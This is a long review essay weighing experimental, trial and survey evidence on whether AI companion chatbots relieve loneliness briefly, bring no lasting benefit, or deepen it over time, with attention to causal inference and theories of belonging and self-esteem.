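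Short relief can still be worth having. A man who feels lonely every evening after his children have gone to bed may be glad of a conversation that makes the evening easier, even if he feels the same the next night. The experiments suggest that a companion could then help him again about as much. There is less evidence about people with severe loneliness, because the researchers did not select participants for being lonely, and average loneliness scores before a chat were mostly between 30 and 45 out of 100.

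Researchers who doubt the lasting value of companions do not necessarily dispute their immediate effect. The team whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* accepts that brief chats have immediate benefits, although its own two-week trial with students was much less favourable to chatbots. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* is more cautious and classes even experimental evidence that companions reduce loneliness as "emerging". The evidence for relief in the minutes after a chat is stronger than that label suggests, since De Freitas and colleagues found this relief with two generations of model, with and without a starting question, and against a neutral assistant. However, almost all of this evidence comes from one team and one custom-built chatbot, and none of the team's experiments lasted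 longer than a week.

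## The view that companions bring no lasting benefit

Some researchers think a chat usually makes a lonely evening easier but leaves the person just as lonely two weeks later. They rely on randomised trials lasting two to four weeks. In four such trials, people who talked to a chatbot did not end up significantly less lonely than the comparison groups. But only two of the four randomly assigned anyone to do something other than talk to a chatbot, and both were too small to detect a modest benefit reliably.

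### A student, a chatbot or a diary

Li, Folk, Singh, Ungar and Dunn (2026), published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, compared a supportive chatbot with a human stranger. This account of their trial is based on a UBC Psychology press release (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*), an interview with Li and press reports, not on the journal article.

The team recruited 296 university students in their first semester. Many new students have just left their families and old friends, like the people in Bahar's example who have moved to a new place, so they were a good group for studying relief of state loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities on Discord, a messaging app: texting another first-semester student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day.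 The students answered the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15, and filled in a short survey every day.

Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, but the researchers designed its character carefully. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*, that they wanted an ideal friend for a new student, who listened closely, acknowledged feelings, responded encouragingly to good news and didn't judge. Nearly the same qualities make up synthetic mindfulness in the Durham study.

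Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for students who texted Sam, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The diary writers' loneliness also fell by about 2%. If these are percentages of the starting score, a student who began at 40 on the 20-to-80 scale would be at about 36 after two weeks of texting a peer, and at about 39 after texting Sam or keeping a diary. Without the diary group for comparison, the 2% drop among students who texted Sam might have been mistaken for a small benefit.

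If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4. Li's team could therefore have missed a small benefit from Sam, but a large one is unlikely because the chatbot and diary groups changed by similar amounts.

Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. However, positive mood and perceived isolation improved only in the peer group, Li told Hepburn.

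### Giving support as well as receiving it

The researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy and engagement, and Sam scored well above the human partners on both. Poor listening is therefore unlikely to explain Sam's failure. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than other students showed towards their human partners.

Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it. Suppose a student writes that she is homesick, and her partner replies that he is too. His reply is short and not especially warm, but she can ask how he is coping and perhaps cheer him up, which would give her some reason to feel that she matters to him. Sam would have replied at greater length and with more sympathy, but she would have had nobody to support.

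The conversations are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the team didn't randomly vary whether students could give support. Students may have offered Sam little empathy because they never felt close to it, and that lack of closeness may have kept them lonely. A better test would be to give half the participants a chatbot that describes troubles of its own. De Freitas points out that AI companions can already express needs and vulnerabilities, but he worries that this makes users feel responsible for the companion and reluctant to leave. Even if Li is right, it isn't yet known whether caring for something that only appears to need care would have the same benefit.

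A fellow new student is also going through the same experience, which Li thinks a chatbot can't share. A peer knows other people, too, and can bring a new friend along to a study group or a party. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the participants in the human group exchanged contact details. These students had gained an acquaintance, which brought their actual relationships a little closer to the ones they wanted. If this explanation is right, a chatbot with better conversation would still not have matched the peers.

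The researchers kept the chat rooms open for another week and tracked who returned. About 33% of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the diary writers. The students evidently found Sam more appealing than a diary, although it had not reduced loneliness any more than the diary had.

### Doubts about the comparison

Students in the peer group briefly met their partners in the laboratory before they started texting. De Freitas reasonably raises this as a problem. Even a short meeting may have made the partner seem more real or trustworthy, so some of the peer group's improvement may have come from the meeting rather than the texts. But this does not affect the comparison between Sam and the diary, because neither of those groups met a partner. The evidence that Sam did no better than a diary is therefore sounder than the evidence that texting a stranger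 works better than texting a chatbot.

De Freitas also says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions, which matters because a companion that forgets everything overnight would be a poor test of friendship over two weeks. Li told Hepburn that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a memory, so it could bring up, for example, a barbecue that a student had mentioned days before. That answers most of the objection, although Li did not describe how well the memory worked.

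The choice of participants is a more serious limitation. Dunn, the senior author, notes that university students have many opportunities to meet people and that companions might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with. Their scores still had room to fall, since the peer group's did, but the trial can't show what Sam would do for someone who is severely lonely and has nobody to text.

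Trials with older people don't yet fill the gap. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials of chatbots and robots, with 190 participants in total. The average effect on loneliness was −0.67 on a scale similar to d, which would be a medium to large reduction, but the margin of error ran from −2.57, a very large benefit, to +1.23, a large harm. Results also varied so much between the three trials that their average means little.

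### Three longer trials

Researchers have run several longer trials with adults of all ages. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), from Princeton, compared Replika with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI, varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. In the largest trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made warmer and colder versions of one chatbot.

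| Trial | People | Length | Required use | What the researchers randomly assigned | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | One message a day | Chatbot, human peer or diary | Fell only with a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | 5 minutes a day | Topic, and text or one of two voices | No significant difference |
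| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Warmth, topic and memory | No significant effect of warmth or memory on a measure combining loneliness and social connectedness |

#### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano used a real companion app, Replika, and a good control activity. The control group played Wordle, Connections and a small crossword on the New York Times site. Like chatting with Replika, these games involve typing words alone on a screen, offer something new each day and are fairly enjoyable. If Replika had reduced loneliness more than the games did, it would have been hard to attribute the benefit to a pleasant break.

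Participants answered the 20-question UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health. Low use can't explain this, because both groups did their daily task on an average of 6.6 days a week and sent in screenshots to prove it. The main weakness is that 155 people completed the trial, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was about 0.45. It could therefore have missed a small or even a fairly useful benefit.

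The groups did differ on one measure, the wish for company, support or someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, people using Replika reported a stronger wish, averaging 1.95 on day 7 compared with 1.46 among the game players. The difference was similar on day 14 and had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect socially. It could be good news if talking to Replika reminded people that they enjoy conversation and they then called a friend, but someone who wants more company and doesn't get it is, by definition, lonelier.

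Users' own opinions were a poor guide to whether the app had helped them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on the social health scale were no different from those of people who saw it as less humanlike. Asking users only whether their companion had helped them would not have revealed this.

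#### Warm chatbots against cold ones

Kirk's team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, could measure small effects because they had many more participants. They adjusted the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act more or less eager to build a relationship. The five versions ranged from a formal, distant one to one that joked, talked about feelings and claimed experiences it had never had. The team assigned each person in a census-matched sample of British adults to one version. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with a model that could or couldn't remember earlier chats.

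After a month, people with a warm version of the companion scored 0.04 standard deviations better on the combined social measure than people with a cold one. The margin of error ran from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. Even the top of that range is half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect, so a shortage of participants can't explain this result.

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than a neutral assistant within fifteen minutes. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that a similar difference in warmth has almost no effect over a month. The studies used different chatbots, and Kirk's measure combined loneliness with the size and strength of people's social networks, which change slowly. Still, we would expect this contrast if warmth affects how people feel during and just after a conversation but not their lives between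 conversations.

Memory made no difference to social health either, although people noticed it, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. So even if Sam forgot more than Li intended, that probably wasn't why Sam failed.

Like Fang's trial, Kirk's had no randomised group without a chatbot, so if warm and cold versions reduced loneliness equally, comparing them would show no difference. Kirk and colleagues tried to address this by adding 1,506 people who had a single conversation and then none for a month. They conclude that four weeks of use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". But they didn't randomly assign people to the single conversation or the month of use, so differences between the two samples could hide a benefit or create the appearance of one.

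The most surprising result from this extra comparison is that people who discussed politics for a month scored slightly better on emotional health than people who had had one conversation, while people who discussed their own emotions did not. Emotional health here covers depression, anxiety and general well-being. In the randomised trial, too, emotional conversations led to marginally worse emotional health than political ones. Kirk and colleagues think emotional chats may do no direct harm but may take up time that people could spend on something more helpful.

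#### Trials that point the other way

De Freitas cites a six-week trial he helped run, in which college students assigned a wellness app with an AI companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students not assigned it. This is the best evidence against the view that companions bring no lasting benefit, because it covers a longer period than any of the four trials in the table. But the control group did nothing, so the app may have helped by giving students a daily routine, or wellness exercises that would work without a companion. Li's diary and Guingrich and Graziano's word games were meant to rule out explanations like these.

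A much larger trial with a similar control group produced the opposite result. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they nevertheless enjoyed the conversations, and that the trial had 12,365 participants. The French participants were not given a companion built to support well-being, which might explain part of the difference from the students' results.

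### How much people chose to use the chatbot

Press reports of Fang's trial have often led with the finding that heavier users were lonelier. This finding is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the topic and whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT. They required at least five minutes of use a day, and participants decided how much longer to continue.

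An early version of the paper suggested that some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", but a later version reports no significant effects of the conditions the researchers assigned. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more, however, had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in. Guingrich and Graziano, who reviewed the study, describe these associations as statistically significant but small.

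A third factor could cause both heavy use and loneliness. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may end the month among the heaviest users and the loneliest, even if ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness. Adjusting for initial loneliness wouldn't solve this, because he wasn't lonely at the start.

De Freitas and colleagues found the opposite correlation within single sessions, where people who sent more messages got more relief. Both patterns could be causal, if a long chat helps more that night but long chats every night do harm, or neither could be. To find out, researchers would need to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour, which none of the four trials did. The problem is greater in year-long surveys such as *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, because people choose whether to use a chatbot as well as how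 much.

Random assignment has its own drawback, because most people who join a trial for pay would never have downloaded a companion. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it at all, compared with 40 of the 65 game players. The trials therefore measure the effect of giving companions to ordinary people. If companions have lasting benefits for the minority who take to them, the average might not show it, because most participants don't.

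### Brief relief and no lasting change

De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after a chat, and Li's team found that two weeks of chats with Sam left students about as lonely as a diary did. These results are compatible and might even have been predicted from each other, because in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, companion users arrived for each session about as lonely as people who had never used a companion. Li's students took their final loneliness test the day after the two weeks ended, when most of the relief from the last chat would have worn off.

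The questions also differ, since the UCLA scale measures how often people feel lonely rather than how they feel right now. A pleasant conversation each evening doesn't give people anyone new to turn to, so most of their answers should stay the same.

A rough calculation suggests that trials could easily miss relief that lasts only a few hours. In the week-long experiment, a session lowered loneliness by 5.9 points out of 100 (d = 0.20). If all of that relief lasted two hours and then stopped, average loneliness over a 16-hour waking day would fall by only 0.7 points (5.9 × 2 ÷ 16), and the effect would shrink to d = 0.025. A simple trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Even if the relief lasted eight hours, d would be 0.10, far below what Li's trial or Guingrich and Graziano's could reliably detect.

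So the trials show that the relief probably didn't build up into something larger, not that it was false. For that to happen, a chat would have to change something that outlasts it, such as how the person sees themselves, how they approach other people or whom they know. Li calls the chatbot a "digital painkiller", which dulls the symptom for a while without treating its cause.

Li says that perceived isolation didn't improve in the daily surveys, though it should have if chatting with Sam relieved loneliness each day. If the students filled in the survey hours after their chat, the result fits a short-lived effect. If they did so immediately, Sam may have eased bad moods without easing loneliness even briefly, and De Freitas and colleagues' results would apply less widely than they seem to. Li seems to favour short-lived relief, having told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely or more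 connected when researchers ask them straight after a chat.

The immediate benefit may also shrink with repetition. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a conversation with a warm model improved people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than a conversation with a cold one, but the boost from the warm models declined by about a tenth of a point per session over the month. People's sense that the AI understood them also fell, by 1.7 points a week across all versions and faster with the warm ones. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief of loneliness mainly to feeling heard, so the relief might eventually weaken as people feel less understood. Their own study found no such weakening after the first day, but it lasted only a week.

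### Wanting more while liking it less

Even if companions bring no lasting benefit, the millions of people who keep using them may do so because brief comfort is still worth having. Kirk and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a distinction in addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to have it again). The two normally rise and fall together, but a person can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

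In their trial, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew from week to week, and faster with the warm models. Much of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. People given a warm model also became more interested in using AI for companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100 compared with those given a cold one.

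Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how their ratings of liking and wanting the AI changed over the month. For 45%, both rose, as they might with a new friend. Another 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. Some people's ratings would drift that way by chance, so the comparison between randomised groups is more informative than the 23% itself. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. When the researchers compared warm models discussing personal matters with cold ones discussing politics, it was one more for every 11. A user with this pattern would keep returning to a companion that they enjoyed less and that had not made them any less lonely.

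## The view that continued use deepens loneliness

Some researchers think lonely people who keep using AI companions end up lonelier than they would have been without them. They accept that a chat can feel good at the time, but they worry about a vicious circle in which a lonely person turns to a chatbot, spends less time with other people, grows lonelier and turns to the chatbot more.

The main evidence comes from surveys repeated over a year and from a single survey of people who use Character.AI, a companion platform. Both link using chatbots for company with feeling worse, but both also contain signs that lonely people are more likely to seek out chatbots. Chatbot use may therefore explain only part of the link, or none of it.

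### Snacks and meals

In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Yutong Zhang, who led the Character.AI study, calls AI companionship a "social snack". The article's writer, Alexander Gelfand, likens it to junk food because it is an appealing short-term fix for loneliness but lacks what long-term emotional health requires. Zhang and her co-author Dora Zhao suspect it falls short because a chatbot can't share personal experiences the way a friend can and may respond badly to someone in distress, and because companies design companions to keep people talking.

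In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the trial with Sam, says that a starving person who has only chips should eat them, and that someone deprived of company might likewise reasonably turn to a chatbot. But she worries that people will let chatbots replace better forms of "social nourishment".

The comparison of companions to snacks combines two claims. The first is that a companion, like a snack that doesn't nourish, leaves a lonely person about as lonely as before. This fits the trials in which chatbot users ended up no less lonely than a control group. The second is that a companion reduces the desire for human company, as a snack spoils the appetite for a meal, and so leaves the person lonelier than if they had never used one. Companions would deepen loneliness only if the second claim were true. Aalto University's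 *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research combining Reddit posts with interviews, which found that companions can pull users away from important relationships in this way.

### Four surveys in twelve months

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They wanted to know whether using chatbots socially predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts later use.

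*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey. Half of them lived in the UK, and their average age was 40. In each survey, participants said how often they had used chatbots over the past four months for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey. Because the question was about purpose and not product, a personal conversation with an AI assistant could count as well as one with an AI companion.

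Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated participants had felt from other people over the same four months, and with a broader, more stable measure of their overall social connection.

| Link tested | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Lonelier now, more chatbot use four months later | Found | Found |
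| More chatbot use now, lonelier four months later | Found | Not significant |

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their findings "initial evidence" that both may happen and urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

The abstract, interviews and press reports include no coefficients, so it is unclear how much lonelier people became. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, the study's publisher, that she would expect the changes to be "relatively subtle".

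### Comparing people with their own earlier answers

Repeated surveys let researchers separate changes within a person from differences between people. Suppose Anna usually rates her isolation at 5 out of 7, Ben usually rates his at 2, and Anna uses a chatbot more often. A single survey would show only that the heavier user is lonelier. With several surveys, researchers can subtract each person's own average, which removes the 3-point gap between Anna and Ben. If Anna then tends to rate her isolation at 5.5 after periods when she used the chatbot more than usual, the extra half point is evidence that use predicts isolation.

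This method removes the influence of anything about Anna that stays the same all year, such as shyness or living far from her family. A simpler method adjusts only for the previous answer. For example, researchers might take people who gave the same isolation rating in April and check whether those who were using chatbots more were lonelier by August. This removes less, because one answer is an imprecise record of how lonely someone usually is. Folk and Dunn write that "increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness", which suggests they used the first method but doesn't confirm it.

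Both methods help with reverse causation, the possibility that loneliness causes chatbot use. If Anna used the chatbot in April because she was already isolated, the model adjusts for that isolation when estimating the link between her April use and her August answer.

A cause that changes during the year is harder to rule out. If Anna becomes depressed in March, she may talk to a chatbot more by April and feel more isolated by August, even if the chatbot has done her no harm.

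Folk and Dunn asked about major life events that might affect both chatbot use and loneliness, including moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. A breakup is an unlikely explanation, because people who had been through one tended to feel less connected four months later but didn't turn to chatbots more. A list of events is less likely to pick up a slowly worsening depression or a friendship that fades over several months.

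Many participants also missed surveys. According to Hedrih, 979 people completed all four and another 466 completed three. The other 704, about a third, completed only one or two. Someone who answered only once can't show a change in loneliness. If chatbot users who had become less lonely were more likely to stop answering, the remaining responses would make chatbots look worse than they are.

### One measure out of two

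Chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation but not less social connection. Dunn's explanation is that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months of chatting wouldn't be expected to change. Someone can feel more isolated than usual and still think of herself as a person with good friends.

That is plausible, but chance could also explain it. A statistical test with the usual threshold has a 5% probability of finding an effect where none exists, and two independent tests have about a 10% probability of producing at least one such false positive (1 − 0.95²). Exploratory analyses increase the risk because researchers who haven't fixed every choice in advance have more opportunities to find a pattern that is only noise. The result needs repeating with a new sample and a prediction made beforehand.

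The wording of the question could also make loneliness appear to rise more than it did. Someone who starts confiding in a chatbot instead of her sister may correctly report feeling more isolated "from other people" without minding. But emotional isolation is close to emotional loneliness, which a chatbot confidant might seem best placed to relieve. If chatbots relieved this kind of loneliness over several months, more use should have predicted less isolation.

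The finding is consistent with De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, in which people felt less lonely just after a chat. Dunn's earlier research also found that people feel connected and positive immediately after talking to a chatbot, but she argues that this is weak evidence about long-term effects. A chat could relieve loneliness for an evening, but regular chats could still gradually weaken a person's friendships.

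### A survey of Character.AI users

For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2026. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only those who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Half had used it for more than a year.

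The team identified companionship use in three ways. When asked for one main reason for using the chatbots, only 11.8% of participants chose companionship. But 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. The researchers also analysed 4,664 conversations donated by 237 participants, and a language model classed at least one conversation as companionship for 92.9% of these participants. Many people who gave entertainment as their main reason were evidently also using the chatbots for company.

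To measure well-being, the researchers asked participants to rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, then averaged the answers. The statements covered satisfaction with life, feeling good, feeling bad, loneliness, support from others and belonging.

People who gave companionship as their main reason for use scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users of the same age, sex, relationship status and intensity of use. The spread of answers to the six statements implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the difference is roughly d = 0.36, a small-to-medium effect. Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions or their donated conversations.

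The size of the gap depends on what the researchers adjust for. The 0.48 figure compares companionship users with people who used the chatbots just as intensely for other reasons. When the researchers adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives instead of intensity of use, the gap was only 0.22 points, or about d = 0.17.

#### Heavier use

Overall, heavier users had higher well-being, although one might expect the opposite if continued use did harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider among heavy users. Their coefficients suggest that this was because other heavy users were better off, not because companionship users felt worse the more they used the chatbots. Among other users, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each additional standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users, this increase was 0.31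 points smaller, so their well-being was about the same however intensely they used the chatbots.

The intensity score also measures more than time. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), lists the score's seven questions, which include whether people are proud to say they use the chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. A high score partly reflects enthusiasm, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic.

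#### Self-disclosure

In human relationships, disclosing private thoughts and feelings usually goes with closeness and better well-being. But among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, well-being was about 0.30 points lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose, while among other users it was 0.08 points higher.

The chatbots may have responded poorly to what people told them, but the questions suggest another explanation. Participants rated statements such as "I feel less shy when communicating with a character chatbot". Someone who is afraid of people would agree strongly, and that fear could both lower their well-being and lead them to seek company from a chatbot.

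The donated conversations also suggest that much of the users' distress came before their chatbot use. Where users revealed a lot about themselves, the most common topic was emotional distress (60.8%), and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about childhood trauma was probably unhappy before the conversation began.

The results for disclosure and heavy use are also less certain than the overall gap. They come from the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason, and neither was significant when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions.

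#### Small social networks

Participants reported how many relatives and friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Overall, 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason, and this share was about 3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation drop in network size. Well-being was also much lower among people with small networks, falling by about half a point for each standard deviation drop.

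Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companions helped make up for a small social network. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being about equally in people with small and large networks, though the margin of error was wide enough to allow a modest difference in either direction.

The coefficients in the final version of the study don't support some descriptions of it. In an early abstract, Zhang and colleagues listed a lack of strong human support among the conditions that made the link worse. Stanford HAI reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, especially those seeking companionship. In the final version, each additional standard deviation of intensity goes with 0.36 points more well-being for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average, but only 0.14 points more for someone whose network is one standard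 deviation above average.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same numbers less favourably. They point out that having a large network makes less difference to well-being among heavy users, and suggest that chatbots may weaken the benefit people get from their friends. Heavy use may also help people who have few friends. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Well-being and loneliness

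Only one of the six well-being statements was "I feel lonely", so the combined score doesn't show how large any difference in loneliness was. Companionship users were probably lonelier than everyone else, because people who scored badly on one statement tended to score badly on the others. But the 0.48-point gap could have arisen without any difference in loneliness if companionship users had scored 0.58 points lower on each of the other five statements.

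Participants' comments about loneliness in the supplement are mixed. One person said they had stopped making friends because of the chatbots and become very lonely. Another said they would turn to a character when feeling low, then remember it was fictitious and feel lonelier. A third formed no real connection with the chatbots but said that talking to them eased loneliness and made it easier to get through each day. All three accounts may be accurate, but in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people's opinions of what Replika had done for them were a poor guide to their scores.

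### Lonelier users or harmful chatbots

Chatbot users can be much lonelier than other people simply because lonely people are more likely to use chatbots. Suppose 20 out of every 100 people are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a chatbot for company. Of the 14 users, 6 (43%) are lonely, compared with 14 of the 86 non-users (16%). The users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot in this example has no effect on anyone.

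Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and they acknowledge in the limitations section of their *Nature Human Behaviour* paper that reverse causation or some unmeasured difference between users could explain their results. The press article leaves out this warning. Diyi Yang, the senior author, was less cautious in the interview with Stanford HAI, saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't establish that, because it has no record of how people felt before they started using Character.AI.

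Other surveys suggest that differences between users matter a great deal. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Predictors included neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people. Neither this result nor Zhang's can prove that companion use causes benefit or harm, but the Japanese study shows that the link isn't negative everywhere.

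*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the advantage of following the same people over time. It again found that sustained engagement with Character.AI was associated with lower well-being. But participants decided how much to use the chatbots, as they did in Folk and Dunn's research, so something else that changed during the study could still explain the result.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they have been short and their results are mixed. UBC Psychology stresses that the trial with Sam does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, but in the much larger French trial, people assigned to have personal conversations with AI did become lonelier. In the trial by Kraut, Yang and their colleagues, 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Two weeks after going back to using AI, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group.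 But 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about companionship. A more direct test would compare long-standing companion users who were asked to stop for several months with others who carried on.

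## Do belonging and self-esteem explain the relief?

Bahar and colleagues think that an attentive companion makes users feel that they belong and that they matter, and that both feelings relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues' Study 5 supports the first part of this explanation, because people who felt more heard by a chatbot tended to get more relief. Evidence for the rest is weaker. Self-esteem may rise alongside the relief without causing it, and belonging is so close to the opposite of loneliness that the two are partly linked by definition.

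### The need to belong

In *The Need to Belong*, the psychologists Baumeister and Leary (1995) argue that people have a basic drive to form and keep a few lasting, positive relationships, and that this drive can be almost as compelling as the need for food. To satisfy it, a person needs both frequent, pleasant contact with the same few people and a stable bond in which each cares about the other's welfare.

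A bond without contact, or contact without a bond, only partly satisfies the need to belong. Baumeister and Leary describe women who had recently moved to Boston and were often lonely despite strong marriages, because they had no local friends and their husbands were at work all day. Couples who lived apart for their jobs missed even small talk. Baumeister and Leary call this evidence methodologically weak, though the findings are similar across very different groups. Contact without a bond doesn't seem to be enough either, since the amount of social contact people have is a poor guide to how lonely they are.

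An AI companion can easily provide frequent, pleasant contact with the same partner. A bond is harder to provide because the theory requires both partners to care about each other. Baumeister and Leary cite research in which people's satisfaction with a relationship rose with both the benefits they received and the sacrifices they made, although simple self-interest would predict that sacrifices lower satisfaction. People preferred relationships in which both sides gave and received care, which fits Li's explanation of why Sam failed. On this theory, a companion should leave its user better off than someone with neither contact nor a bond, but worse off than someone with a friend.

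Bahar and colleagues use "belonging" more loosely, to mean feeling accepted, valued and connected, which someone could feel during a single conversation. A bond takes longer to form, as two people gradually share experiences and confidences. In De Freitas and colleagues' week of daily chats, the relief was greatest on the first day and then levelled off. If a growing bond were behind it, the relief should have increased over the week, since the companion remembered earlier conversations. A week may be too short for a bond to form, but the relief on the first day must have come from something quicker, such as a passing sense of acceptance or pleasant company.

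### One-sided ties to books and television

Bahar's comparison of companions with books and television has a long history in media research. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a "parasocial" relationship to Horton and Wohl, who used the term for the one-sided but emotional ties that audiences form with television and radio figures. Viewers often experience these ties as meaningful and intimate, although the presenter or character doesn't know the viewers exist. People can therefore feel connected without receiving attention from anyone.

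De Freitas compares AI companions with celebrities, who also seem to have an inner life but generally don't respond to a particular fan, sympathise with her or validate her feelings. A companion appears to do all three, and it is always available.

This difference could help separate belonging from self-esteem. A woman who rewatches a favourite series may feel at home among its characters, but none of them has shown any interest in her, so the series gives her no reason to feel worthy of attention. If it relieved her loneliness as much as a companion did, a sense of connection would be enough on its own to relieve loneliness. The closest existing comparison, between the chatbot and YouTube in De Freitas and colleagues' Study 3, was too small to establish a difference, and fifteen minutes of YouTube is a poor substitute for characters someone has known for years.

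### Self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance

In the 1999 article *Making Sense of Self-Esteem*, Leary describes self-esteem as a gauge of how much other people value and accept us. He calls this sociometer theory. Early humans who lost their place in a group were less likely to survive, so people may have evolved a way to monitor their standing with others. Their self-esteem rises when someone praises or loves them and falls when they notice signs of rejection. The unpleasant feeling when it falls prompts them to repair the relationship.

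Events that other people know about affect self-esteem much more than private ones, which is evidence that self-esteem isn't purely a person's own judgement of themselves. If it were, failing an exam should hurt just as much when nobody else finds out.

The theory creates a problem for the Durham explanation. Low self-esteem often goes with loneliness, but Leary calls it a "coeffect rather than a cause", meaning that a history of rejection produces both. He wrote that there was no direct evidence that self-esteem causes any thought, emotion or behaviour. Programmes designed to raise self-esteem do help people, but he attributes this to their other components, such as social skills training, which make participants feel more valued by others.

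If Leary is right, the two pathways are one. Feeling accepted by the companion both relieves a user's loneliness and raises her self-esteem. Users with higher self-esteem would report less loneliness in surveys, but raising self-esteem alone would not relieve loneliness, because self-esteem only reflects how accepted people feel. Designers who followed the Durham team's advice to strengthen self-esteem might then add praise that did nothing for loneliness unless it also made users feel accepted.

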